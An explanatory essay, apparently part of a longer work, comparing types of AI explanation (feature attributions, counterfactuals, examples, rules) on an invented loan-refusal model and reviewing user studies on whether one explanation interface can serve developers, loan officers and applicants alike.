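# Why users of the same AI system prefer different explanations, and whether one interface can serve them all

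## The main types of explanation, shown on one loan decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system behaves in general. Interest grew during the 2010s, as public concern spread about models that scored criminal defendants and borrowers. Researchers now have dozens of techniques, which provide different kinds of information. Some list the factors that counted towards a result, while others retrieve a similar case or work out what would have had to be different for the result to change.

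People who use the same system for the same task often disagree about which kind of explanation they want. Designers have tried four main solutions: a separate interface for each audience, one interface that offers many kinds of explanation, a conversation in which users ask for what they need, and software that adapts to the individual. To compare these designs, we need to be clear about what each kind of explanation contains, because two explanations of one decision can both be correct and still point to different factors. A small invented lender illustrates this. Its model is a classifier, which sorts cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse", and most of the research concerns classifiers.

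### A refused application

The lender's model uses three facts about an applicant: yearly income in thousands, the debt ratio (the percentage of income that goes on repaying debts) and the number of missed payments on record. It combines them into a score:

log-odds of approval = 1.0 + 0.05 × (income − 50) − 0.04 × (debt ratio − 30) − 0.6 × (missed payments)

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that separate contributions add up. A score of zero corresponds to a 50% chance, and the lender approves applicants who score above zero. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 45 and two missed payments. Her score is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 − 1.2 = −1.3, which converts to a 21% chance of approval, so the lender turns her down.

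The shortest explanation she could receive is a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to its own output, which here is 79%. The score gives no reasons, and how useful it is depends on calibration. A well-calibrated model is right in about 79 of every 100 cases where it reports 79%. For some users the score is enough, since they can use it to pick out the cases that need a second look.

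*Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) sorts most other explanations by whether they consist of features, examples or rules. It defines each type by the kind of information it gives, regardless of which algorithm produces it. This is useful because several algorithms can produce the same bar chart, and viewers rarely know which one was used.

### The factors that counted

A feature attribution is a list or heatmap showing how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Jin and colleagues write it as y = Σ aᵢtᵢ, where y is the outcome and aᵢ is the attribution for feature tᵢ. One way to get these numbers for the refused applicant is to compare her with an ordinary applicant, say one with an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments, who scores 1.0 and gets the loan. The refused applicant scores 2.3 points lower, with income contributing −0.5, debt −0.6 and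 missed payments −1.2. By this measure, the missed payments are the main reason for the refusal.

The formula above is simple enough to work out by hand. For more complicated models, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Their method, SHAP, starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how far the prediction moves at each step. The order can affect the result, because income may count for more once the debt ratio is known, so SHAP averages over the possible orders. In practice it often uses a sample of them, since the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing the credit has all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the prediction,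 an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature never loses credit when its contribution grows. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is weight × (value − average value). The income figure above has that form, with 50 in place of the average: 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For an image, LIME greys out patches and produces a heatmap of the ones that mattered. The formula only has to match the model near the original case, but if the model is strongly nonlinear even there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

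Attributions depend on a comparison that somebody had to choose, even though they look like plain facts about the applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase the unstated question as "Compared to what?" If we replace the reference applicant in the lender's model with another who also scores exactly 1.0 (income 70, debt ratio 40, one missed payment), the attributions become −1.5 for income, −0.2 for debt and −0.6 for missed payments. Income is now the main reason for the refusal, though neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Attribution algorithms differ in choices of this sort, and their results can differ widely. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1).

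### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Formally, it is the case x′ with the smallest distance d(x′, x) from the original case x among all cases with a different outcome. If the applicant's income were 67 and everything else stayed the same, her score would rise to 0.05, which is enough for approval. Removing both missed payments instead would raise her score only to −0.1, so the lender would still refuse.

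The factor with the largest attribution is therefore not the one whose change would help. The two results are consistent because the attribution measures how far she falls short of a particular reference applicant, while the counterfactual measures how far she is from the point where the decision flips. Her income also has much more room to rise than her missed payments have to fall, since they can't go below zero.

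Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, also begin with a refused loan. They note that changing the most important feature may be impossible, or may not be enough to flip the decision. Their method, DiCE, returns several counterfactuals, which are altered cases that get the desired outcome, stay close to the original and differ from one another. Users can rule out changes that they cannot make. The refused applicant's options might be to earn 67 thousand, to cut the debt ratio to 12 percent, or to earn 43 thousand with a clean payment record. Which change is smallest depends on how one weighs a thousand of income against a percentage point of debt. DiCE divides each numerical change by the typical spread of that feature in the data. This is a reasonable convention, but a statistically small change may still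 be very hard for the applicant to make.

Features also change together. The applicant spends 18 thousand a year on her debts (45% of 40 thousand), and if that stays fixed, a rise in income lowers her debt ratio automatically. An income of 56 thousand is then enough. The figure of 67 thousand applies only if her debts grow in proportion to her pay. A search that changes each feature independently can recommend the impossible, such as gaining a higher degree while growing younger, so Mothilal and colleagues add a filter for this kind of problem.

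*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines a counterfactual more strictly, as a set of features that reverses the decision when all of them are changed to their reference values, and from which no feature can be left out. With the same reference values as before (50, 30 and 0), changing a single factor isn't enough to get the applicant her loan. Changing missed payments and income together reverses the decision, as does changing missed payments and debt. Missed payments are again part of every explanation, because income can't rise above 50 under this definition.

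To compare the two types on real data, Fernández-Loría and colleagues took 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a system that refused anyone with an estimated default risk above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refused loans they examined. Yet one of those loans had six counterfactual explanations and another had fifteen, with only one in common. For one applicant, they then let only the loan amount and income vary. Changing either was enough to get the loan approved. When the cut-off was 2.5 percentage points stricter, the applicant had to change both, but SHAP gave each factor a weight of 0.5 under both cut-offs.

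Both types of explanation describe only the model. A higher income would change this lender's decision, but neither explanation can show whether it would make the applicant more likely to repay.

### Comparable cases and rules

A similar example is the past case x′ closest to the case being judged, x, whatever the outcome of x′. The usual algorithm, nearest neighbours, computes d(x′, x), the distance from x, for every past case x′ and returns the case with the smallest distance. For the refused applicant, it might return a borrower with an income of 42, a debt ratio of 44 and two missed payments, who got a loan some years ago and defaulted. A loan officer can weigh that case without using statistics. But the comparison depends on the distance measure, which might treat two people as alike while ignoring what an experienced lender would look at first.

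A prototype is a typical case that represents a class, so every refused applicant could see the same one. In image tasks it can also be a typical part of a case, such as the wing of a particular bird species. Jin and colleagues define a prototype in words as a representative instance, and in symbols as the case to which the model assigns the highest probability of belonging to the class. These definitions conflict for the lender's formula, because the applicant the model rates most likely to be refused is an extreme one, with hardly any income and many missed payments. Methods such as k-medoids pick the case nearest the centre of a group, which is closer to what most people mean by typical.

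A rule is an if-then statement that reproduces the model's decision for a range of cases. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a method for finding rules that settle the prediction almost regardless of the other features. A candidate here would be "if income is 40 or less and there are at least two missed payments, refuse." Somebody in that group with a debt ratio under 12.5 could still be approved, but the rule meets the paper's 95% precision threshold if such people make up no more than one in twenty of those it applies to. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time until the rule is precise enough. It prefers rules with wide coverage, which apply to a large share of cases. On Lending Club data, one such rule predicted a bad loan for any FICO score (a standard American credit rating) of 649 or less.

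Each anchor comes from a single case, and the procedure doesn't ensure that anchors for different cases agree. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reproduced the original experiments and found conflicting overlaps between anchors on all three datasets, including the Lending Club loans. An applicant covered by two conflicting anchors could read one rule that predicts approval and another that predicts refusal.

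### One decision or the whole model

Most of the explanations above are local, meaning they explain one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. This lender's formula is itself a short global explanation. For a model with thousands of interacting parts, a global explanation has to be an approximation, such as a simplified set of rules or a ranking of features by their average influence. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in the LIME paper that a few well-chosen individual explanations could give a picture of the whole model.

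It is risky to infer the reasons for one decision from the model's overall weights, or the reverse. Suppose a second applicant has the same income and debt as the first but no missed payments. She scores −0.1, and the lender refuses her too. Missed payments carry a heavy weight in the model but contribute nothing to her refusal. Someone who knows only the weights could wrongly assume that missed payments counted against her, and someone who sees that they dominated the first refusal could just as easily conclude that they dominate every refusal.

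### Who asks what

The refused applicant mostly wants to know what to change. The loan officer who signs the refusal wants to know whether the decision is sound for this particular person. A developer wants to know whether the model behaves sensibly across all applicants, and where it goes wrong. An auditor, perhaps working for a regulator, wants to know whether applicants who are equally likely to repay are treated equally. To find out, the auditor needs to compare many decisions, and to compare pairs of applicants who differ only in something like age or postcode.

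No single explanation type answers every question, even about one person. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) examines this in a scenario about raising a credit card limit. Besides attributions and counterfactuals, it uses a response curve, which shows how the prediction for one applicant changes as a single factor varies.

| Question about one applicant | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Response curve |
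|---|---|---|---|
| Which factors counted most? | Yes | No | No |
| Did this factor help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| What if this factor rose? | No | No | Yes |
| What would bring a better score? | No | Yes | Yes |

People do not reliably notice what an explanation leaves out. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, and seven assumed the features named in a counterfactual were the most important. Three treated the attributions as instructions about what to change, a confusion Fernández-Loría and colleagues had warned about six years earlier.

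Designers commonly match explanation types to job titles. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a loan officer who checks the approval of one applicant by looking at similar people the lender also approved, while another person in the scenario wants an explanation based on the features of his own profile. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which presents IBM's explanation toolkit, adds a data scientist who needs to see how the model behaves overall. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) makes similar pairings, with rules for the data scientist, prototypes for the loan officer, and, for the customer, the factors that would be enough for good credit and those that would change the result. These pairings are plausible, but they illustrate what a toolkit can do and are not evidence of what real loan officers would choose.

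Different people may need different details from the same type of explanation. In the Lending Club case, one applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower, which might satisfy a manager who wants to know why the system refused the loan. Compared with approved applicants with a similar profile, the applicant had asked for only $123 more than expected, and the main difference was income, which was $32,568 lower than expected. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that this second comparison is more useful to the person who wants the loan.

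Job titles also combine traits that can vary independently. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes what people know about machine learning, what they know about the field the data come from, and what they need from an explanation. These are a user's AI background, domain knowledge (here, of lending) and explanation goal. A loan officer may have twenty years of domain knowledge and no AI background. A developer may know a lot about AI and little about lending, and if a bank refuses her a mortgage, she has an applicant's goal and a developer's training. Suresh and colleagues observe that auditors may want the same case-by-case detail as the people who built the model but lack their technical skill.

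Users' goals vary even within one task. In an example from *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a house seller and an estate agent consult the same price prediction. The seller wants to raise the property's value, and the agent wants to know why the prediction differs from her own estimate. *EUCA* also lists other goals, including detecting bias, learning from the system and deciding how far to trust it. If a study finds that developers and loan officers prefer different explanations, the cause could be their goals, AI background or domain knowledge, since the two groups usually differ in all three.

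Users receive these explanations through an explanation interface, which Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, define as the sum of an explanation system's outputs that the user can directly interact with. The interface is separate from the algorithm. A printed refusal letter with one attribution list is a static interface, and a screen where the applicant drags her income upwards and sees the score change is an interactive one. A universal explanation interface is meant for all users of a system and offers several types of explanation for the same output. The lender's version would give every user, including auditors and applicants, access to the three attributions, the income of 67, the past borrower who defaulted and the refusal rule.

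### Liking an explanation and gaining from it

The simplest way to find out which explanations people want is to show them several for the same output and ask them to rank them, as Jin and colleagues did with 32 laypeople and a set of cards. A ranking measures how useful people expect each explanation to be compared with the others they were shown. It doesn't measure how much more useful, so the first choice may be indispensable or only slightly better than the second. A badly drawn chart can also make people rank a good type of explanation low. And people often rank explanations before using any of them to make a decision with consequences.

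A test of understanding, by contrast, has right answers. Some tests ask people to predict what the model will do with new cases. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in the Anchors study, scoring only the predictions people felt confident enough to make, and found that people predicted more accurately and with less effort from rules than from linear explanations. Other tests check whether people have read the explanation itself correctly. Xuan and colleagues gave 316 online participants ten questions about credit applicants. Four could be answered from the explanation shown, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who saw attributions with only a brief note got 68% of the four answerable questions right and 49% of all ten. Participants also rated how easy the explanation was to understand, so the study measured perceived and actual understanding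 separately.

To test decisions, researchers might give loan officers a batch of applications, including some that the model gets wrong, and count the good decisions under each type of explanation. Officers who follow the model's advice when it is wrong are relying on it too much, and an explanation can increase this overreliance even while its users rate it highly. For the refused applicant, the equivalent test is whether she gets the loan next time. Suppose she likes the attribution list best because it is clear and names her missed payments as the main problem. She could wait years for both missed payments to drop off her record, apply again with the same income and debts, and still be refused with a score of −0.1.

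## The case for a separate explanation for each audience

People's training changes what they take from an explanation, so a lender that wants developers, loan officers and applicants to understand the same decision equally well may have to show them different things. For example, an applicant who simply waits for her missed payments to drop off her record has misread a correct explanation. The model's developer, who knows what the figures measure, would probably not make this mistake.

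A developer can read the lender's whole model from its one-line formula, but most applicants have never come across log-odds. Models of this kind, called logistic regressions, count as transparent because a person can follow every step. Even so, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that non-experts may need charts or some other added explanation to understand one. Their definition of explainability therefore depends on the audience. A system is explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy for that audience to understand.

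Colleagues in the same organisation can interpret the same figure differently. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) cites an ethnographic study of how people read an AI system's accuracy score. Business analysts took the score as a measure of whether the system was good or bad, while data scientists wanted to know how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were missed cases.

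### Three audiences or five

Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can we do better explanations?*, turned this view into a full proposal. They reviewed the research and concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to who receives an explanation. They suggested sorting recipients into three groups and giving each group its own kind of explanation, with its own test of quality.

| Audience | Explanation | Test of quality |
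|---|---|---|
| Developers and AI researchers | Inspection of the model, and simulation with simpler stand-in models | Completeness across different scenarios |
| Domain experts | Conversation or interactive charts, in the vocabulary of their field | Comprehension, performance and trust |
| Lay users, such as loan applicants and patients | Several counterfactuals to choose from | Satisfaction questionnaires |

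The groups want explanations for different reasons. Developers need to check and improve the system. Domain experts may hope to learn from it, and anyone who wants the experts to adopt it has to persuade them. The system's decisions can affect lay users' money or rights.

Ribera and Lapedriza also draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described the rules people follow when they cooperate in conversation. Speakers should say only what they have evidence for, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. The rule about evidence applies to every audience, but a designer can't decide how much to say, or what is relevant, without knowing who the explanation is for. In the lender's case, a letter that contained both the applicant's counterfactual and an auditor's comparison of refusal rates would give both readers more information than they need.

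The proposal also has practical advantages. An explanation with one purpose should be easier to design than one that has to meet every requirement, and designers can evaluate it with a measure that suits its audience. But Ribera and Lapedriza did not test the proposal on users, and their measure for lay users, a satisfaction questionnaire, looks too weak because people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. Most of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed misread counterfactuals, and a satisfaction questionnaire would not reveal that.

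Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish five audiences: domain experts who use the model; people affected by its decisions; the data scientists, developers and product owners who build it; managers and executives; and regulators. They also list nine goals that researchers have pursued through explanation, and match each to its main audiences. Fairness, for example, goes with affected people and regulators. Their table of these matches also suggests whom the field was serving in 2019. It cites fifty works on transferability, fourteen on fairness and one on privacy. Transferability, which includes knowing where a model will stop working and reusing what it has learned, is a concern of domain experts and data scientists.

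The same table makes it harder to argue for five separate interfaces, because the audiences share some goals. Domain experts, managers and regulators are all interested in causality, and all five audiences want an explanation to be informative. The table also lists each audience's goals but not the types of explanation that would meet them, so a designer who knows that regulators care about fairness still has to work out what to show them.

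More recent schemes divide audiences differently. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) restates the case for designing around audiences, but uses two broad families of explanation, one for people who build and debug models and one for concerns about law, ethics and trust. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts five classes of stakeholder, with deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, in place of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' managers. These schemes organise a literature or a set of legal duties. Finding out whether different groups read the same explanation differently requires showing it to them.

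### Three robots with identical behaviour

Ehsan and colleagues ran the most useful study for supporters of audience-specific design to cite. They asked participants to imagine being explorers trapped in a protective dome on another planet. To survive, the explorers needed robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. Each participant watched six videos, in which three robots succeeded and failed at this task. All three robots made the same moves, and the main difference between them was the text that appeared as they moved.

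One robot gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language. Another only announced its moves, with sentences such as "I will move right." The third displayed a row of numbers, and participants did not know what they meant or which number belonged to which move. The numbers were Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. The algorithm always chose the move with the highest value, so the numbers were the actual basis of each decision. The first robot's reasons were less closely connected to the decision, because a separate language model, trained on people's explanations, produced the sort of thing a person might say after making that move.

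After the videos, participants ranked the robots on five criteria: how understandable their explanations were, how much confidence they inspired, how intelligent and how friendly they seemed, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. Participants could not give ties and had to justify every ranking in writing.

The AI group were 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at a large American public university. They had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, the family of techniques behind the robots. The other group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Its members reported no knowledge of programming or AI and had never taken an AI class.

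The size of this second group is uncertain. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues give it as 53 in the 2021 preprint of *The Who in Explainable AI* and as 83 in the version published in 2024. Both versions report identical regression results, which would be very unlikely if thirty people had been added. The standard errors suggest that the smaller number is correct. They are roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times as large for the online workers as for the students, and the expected ratio is about 1.35 with 53 workers and about 1.08 with 83.

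Both groups ranked the robots in the same overall order, with reasons first, plain statements second and numbers last, but the strength of their preferences differed. The table below gives odds ratios for all five criteria combined. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and higher ratios mean a stronger preference for the explanation named first.

| Preference | AI students | Online workers without AI knowledge |
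|---|---|---|
| Reasons over plain statements | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Reasons over numbers | 12.3 | 22.6 |
| Plain statements over numbers | 1.6 | 6.9 |

When Ehsan and colleagues compared the groups directly, the online workers had 1.99 times the students' odds of giving plain statements a higher rank, and the students had about 2.15 times the workers' odds of giving numbers a higher rank. Both groups still ranked numbers last, though the AI students did so by a smaller margin. The two ratios largely reflect the same difference, because participants ranked three robots without ties, so one robot could rise only if another fell. Since the groups did not differ detectably in how they ranked the reasons, a group that ranked plain statements higher more or less had to rank numbers lower.

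The students preferred reasons to both alternatives on all five criteria. They found plain statements friendlier and easier to understand than numbers, but thought the robot that gave numbers was more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. The online workers preferred plain statements to numbers on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear favourite. They ranked reasons clearly above plain statements only for friendliness. The group was too small to prove that announcing a move is as good as explaining it, and the combined figures still favour reasons by about three to one.

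### Why both groups trusted the numbers

The written answers help to explain the rankings. Both groups read more into the numbers than they contained, which Ehsan and colleagues call unwarranted faith in numbers. They attribute this to heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use instead of analysing something, and think the two groups used different ones.

The students associated mathematics with logic. Several admitted that they could not follow the robot's method but were reassured that it seemed to have one. One wrote that the "under-the-hood math" made the robot more trustworthy. A few worked out that the robot was choosing the move with the highest value, and fewer guessed that the values had to do with rewards. Most of the others assumed they could work it out if they needed to, perhaps with pen and paper.

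Some of the online workers reasoned in almost the opposite way, taking their own confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence. "Because I could not understand" the output, one explained, "I deemed it to be intelligent." Others thought numbers must be more precise than words, because words leave room for doubt and opinion.

Ehsan and colleagues also found that people used the explanations in ways nobody had planned, which the researchers call appropriation. The researchers had included the plain statements and the numbers as baselines with no explanatory value. But the online workers found the plain statements reassuring, because they could check that the robot did what it had announced. One was glad to see that "nothing crazy is going on." Some took the short sentences as a sign that the robot knew what it was doing.

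The students were more interested in repairs. They expected the numbers to help them find the fault if the robot failed, and one connected this to being an engineer who likes to fix things. The numbers would have been less useful than they hoped, because Q-values show which move the algorithm rates highest but not what led to that rating.

The reasons were popular partly because participants liked the robot that gave them. They described it as funny and said it was like talking to a friend, and some wanted it to succeed because of its personality. According to the 2021 preprint by Ehsan and colleagues, the students were also impressed by the length of its explanations, which they took as evidence of complex thought. They were less impressed by the plain statements because they knew how easily a programmer could produce them. The study therefore can't separate the appeal of having a reason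 from the appeal of a chatty robot.

### From two groups to two designs

These results support the claim that people with different training read the same explanation differently, but they give much weaker support to the claim that each group needs its own design. Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons best, so a designer who had to choose one of the three robots for everybody would choose that one. Ehsan and colleagues suggest combining reasons with Q-values that users can expand if they want them, and one interface could offer that to both groups.

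The study better supports a narrower argument about mistakes. If AI students trust numbers because they look rigorous, and other people trust them because they look mysterious, the same warning may not work for both. Ehsan and colleagues propose showing people with AI training the numbers next to a verbal explanation, so that they stop and consider how little they can learn from the numbers. For people without that training, they propose examples in which incomprehensible numbers turn out to be useless. Both remedies are meant to correct a group's mistake rather than satisfy its preference. An interface that gave AI students numbers because those students rate them more highly would encourage the habit that Ehsan and colleagues warn about.

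AI knowledge also may not have caused the difference. Ehsan and colleagues could not assign it at random, and the students came from a university course while the other participants came from a website for paid tasks. The researchers report no significant difference in age or education between the groups, and all participants were 25 or younger, but they acknowledge that the groups may have differed in their familiarity with technology or in how much they used AI. The students had also just studied the relevant technique, so the result may not apply to AI professionals who work on something else.

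Nobody told participants what to use the explanations for, so the students thought about debugging and the online workers thought about whether the robot was behaving properly. Goals therefore varied with AI background, which complicates the comparison. A study that asked some students to supervise the robot and some online workers to find a fault in it could begin to separate the two. Domain knowledge played little part, since no participant had experience of crossing lava. A later study interviewed users of Merlin, a bird identification app, who had different combinations of AI and bird knowledge.

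The conclusion is also limited because Ehsan and colleagues did not test feature attributions, similar examples or counterfactuals, and unlabelled Q-values are a poor substitute for any of them. The lender's attribution list also contains numbers, but each is labelled with the fact about the applicant it belongs to. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that faith in numbers might help explain why data scientists trust SHAP too much, which is plausible, though their experiment did not involve SHAP.

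Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, came closer to testing ordinary explanations. They gave experts and lay users visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions, and measured both understanding and preference. Expertise made a large difference. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood them significantly less well. This is good evidence that an explanation can suit one audience and fail another. It also shows the danger of choosing an explanation by what its audience prefers.

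The researchers responded by combining the chart and the text, rather than building separate explanations for experts and lay users. The combination improved understanding over the chart alone, especially among lay users, and was no harder to use. Different audiences can struggle with the same explanation for reasons that a single better explanation would fix. Later work by Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, again compared visual, textual and combined explanations, this time for health recommendations.

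Experts also differ in the explanations they need. Ehsan and colleagues cite earlier findings that data scientists may need several tools to understand a model thoroughly, while simple explanations are often enough for novices. This fits the audience view, since a developer's screen full of detail about a model's overall behavior would be little use to most applicants. Hohman and colleagues (2019) studied professional data scientists with Gamut, an interactive tool that shows both how a model behaves overall and how it reached individual predictions. The data scientists had different reasons for wanting to understand a model. They also adapted their explanations to their audience, and had to trade simplicity against completeness. Someone who checks a model and then presents it to managers therefore needs a different explanation for each task.

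### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives a legal reason to treat audiences separately. Article 13 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to provide instructions and to make the systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It lets her ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are covered, so the supplier of a credit model must help the bank that buys it to interpret its output, and the bank may have to explain its decision to an applicant it refuses. Neither article prescribes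 a type of explanation or a separate interface. Both were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The proposal would give credit models until December 2027 at the latest.

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derived four audiences from a review of legal requirements. One is the people who oversee a system. Some of them monitor the system and stop it if something goes wrong, while others approve every output before anyone acts on it. Explanations of single cases suit a loan officer who signs each refusal, but a supervisor who watches for trouble across thousands of applications needs to see when the pattern of refusals changes.

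### People with more than one role

The main objection to audience-specific design is that one person can belong to several audiences. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (2021), which describes user roles at the European Central Bank, separates the business experts who act on a model's recommendations from the end users who rely on the results, but acknowledges that these can be the same people. Similarly, a developer whose own mortgage application fails is both a developer and an applicant. A bank that treats her as a developer might show her the model's overall behaviour when she wants to know how to get a mortgage. If it treats her as an applicant instead, it might hide technical details that she could easily understand and might use to challenge the refusal.

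A defender of separate designs can reply that audiences are defined by situation rather than by type of person. A developer would use the developer's interface at work and the applicant's interface when she applies for a mortgage. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives this view some support. It rejects a single explanation for everyone because users differ in their goals, backgrounds and circumstances, and it recommends collecting users' questions to find out what they need. A bank that did this would soon learn that applicants in every occupation ask what to change to get approved.

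This reply works well for goals, which usually depend on what people are doing at the time, but less well for knowledge, which they keep from one situation to the next. The developer still knows what log-odds are when she opens her refusal letter. To allow for this, the bank would have to divide its audiences further. Even a division based only on high or low AI background, high or low domain knowledge, and two goals would produce eight groups, and the bank would need a way to find out which group each person belonged to.

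Members of the same group may also disagree. When the online workers in the robot study ranked the robots for intelligence, each robot came first, second and third about equally often. None of these workers had AI training, and all had watched the same videos and answered the same question. A designer building an interface for people without AI knowledge would therefore find no majority view in their judgments of intelligence to guide the design.

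Audience labels may still be a useful starting point. IXAII, for example, puts views for different audiences in a single interface. The bank could show the applicant's view first to anyone who has applied for a mortgage, and let the developer move from there to the technical details.

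## The case for one interface with many explanation types

Showing people the view designed for their audience works only until their question changes. Suppose the refused applicant logs in and the applicant's view opens with a counterfactual, that an income of 67 thousand would have got her the loan. She first wants to check that the bank has her details right, so she looks for the inputs. They are correct, so she next wants to know what counted against her, which the attribution list shows. Then she remembers a colleague on similar pay who borrowed from the same bank last year, and she wants to see a similar example. She needs the counterfactual only when she starts to plan her next application.

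She has belonged to the same audience the whole time, so dividing the audiences more finely would not have helped. Supporters of a single interface generalise from cases like hers. An explanation answers a question, and a person's question can change several times in ten minutes while her job, training and AI background stay the same, so any fixed assignment of explanation types to audiences will be wrong some of the time. The user is the first to know what she wants to find out next, so designers should offer every explanation type and let her switch between them. The bank would then no longer have to decide whether to treat a developer whose own mortgage application fails as a developer or as an applicant.

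A single interface with many explanation types can work only if users choose explanations based on the questions they have, and there is decent evidence that they do. Users also have to recognise which type will answer their question, and the evidence on that is much less encouraging.

### Eight questions for a phone app

Designers were building interfaces around users' questions before LIME, SHAP or DiCE existed. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) describes Laksa, an app that shows friends and colleagues whether someone is free to take a call. It uses simple rules to infer this from the person's location, movement and surrounding sounds, the phone's ringer setting, the calendar, and who is asking. For example, if someone is in her office and the microphone picks up talking, Laksa marks her as unavailable. The location, movement and sound are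 themselves estimates, so a wrong status can come from a bad rule or a bad estimate.

Laksa answers eight types of question, most of which carry over easily to the lender.

| Question | What Laksa shows | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The current status | Refused |
| Inputs | The values behind the status | Income 40, debt ratio 45, two missed payments |
| Outputs | The other possible results | Approval |
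| Certainty | The app's confidence in the result | 79% |
| Why? | The conditions or evidence that led to the result | Attributions of −0.5, −0.6 and −1.2 |
| Why not? | What ruled out the result the user expected | A score 1.3 below the cut-off |
| How to? | What would produce a chosen result | An income of 67 |
| What if? | The result after the user changes some inputs | Still refused with no missed payments |

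The first three are requests for plain facts, and the rest are requests for explanations. With only two possible outcomes, "why" and "why not" are nearly the same question. They differ in an app that can detect talking, music or background noise, where a user may want to know why it detected music when she expected talking.

Lim and Dey followed 12 people around a university campus for two to three and a half hours each. Only one had trained in a computing-related field. Each participant acted out three to six scenarios, thinking aloud while using the app on a tablet. In one scenario, the participant was crouching to get a book from the bottom shelf of a library when her phone rang loudly. A colleague was calling because the app had shown her as available, and she had to find out why it had done so.

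The app had mistaken the library for the nearby office. Participants worked this out in different ways. Some began with "why", one of them "because I want to know why". Two checked the inputs and soon noticed the wrong building. Another used "what if" to set the location to the library and the ringer to silent. The app then gave the status she had expected, so she knew the rule was fine and the app had probably sensed something wrongly.

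The choice of question also depended on the task. When people were getting to know the app, they tried everything. When they were deciding whether to ring a friend, they mostly looked at the inputs and made up a story about what the friend was doing. They asked the most questions when the app seemed wrong. Some were satisfied with the certainty figure because it was a single number, and one thought anything above 50% was good enough. Another accepted that a friend was listening to music because the app was 93% certain, then was confused to learn that the friend was in a meeting.

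One participant changed his method during the session. At first, to find out why the app had not recognised an activity, he used "how to" and the inputs to compare the activity's typical values with the current ones by hand. After several scenarios he realised that "why not" made the same comparison for him. An interface designed around his habits in the first hour would have kept him using the slower method.

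This is good evidence that people take different routes to the same answer, though the group was small and there are no counts of how many took each route. It is also evidence that some of those routes were bad. Many participants asked "how to" and searched through the conditions themselves, when "why not" would have picked out the one that mattered. One went through the menu in order. In the library scenario, a participant asked what would make her partly available, saw being in the library listed as a condition, and concluded that the app had located her correctly. She had mistaken a requirement for a fact about where she was. Several people complained about the amount of information, and one said there were too many questions to choose from.

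Participants also judged the app differently after receiving the same explanation. On learning that poor location sensing had caused the call, three forgave the app because they understood how hard it was to tell two neighbouring buildings apart. Two others judged it more harshly than before because they wrongly expected it to be as precise indoors as a GPS device.

In *Why these Explanations?*, Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) match questions to three explanation goals. To find the cause of an output, users can check the inputs for anything odd, ask why, or ask why they didn't get the output they expected. To learn how the system behaves in general, they can use certainty figures or examples. To predict or control it, they can read its rules, ask for a counterfactual, or try out a "what if". So knowing a user's exact goal isn't enough for a designer to infer a single explanation type.

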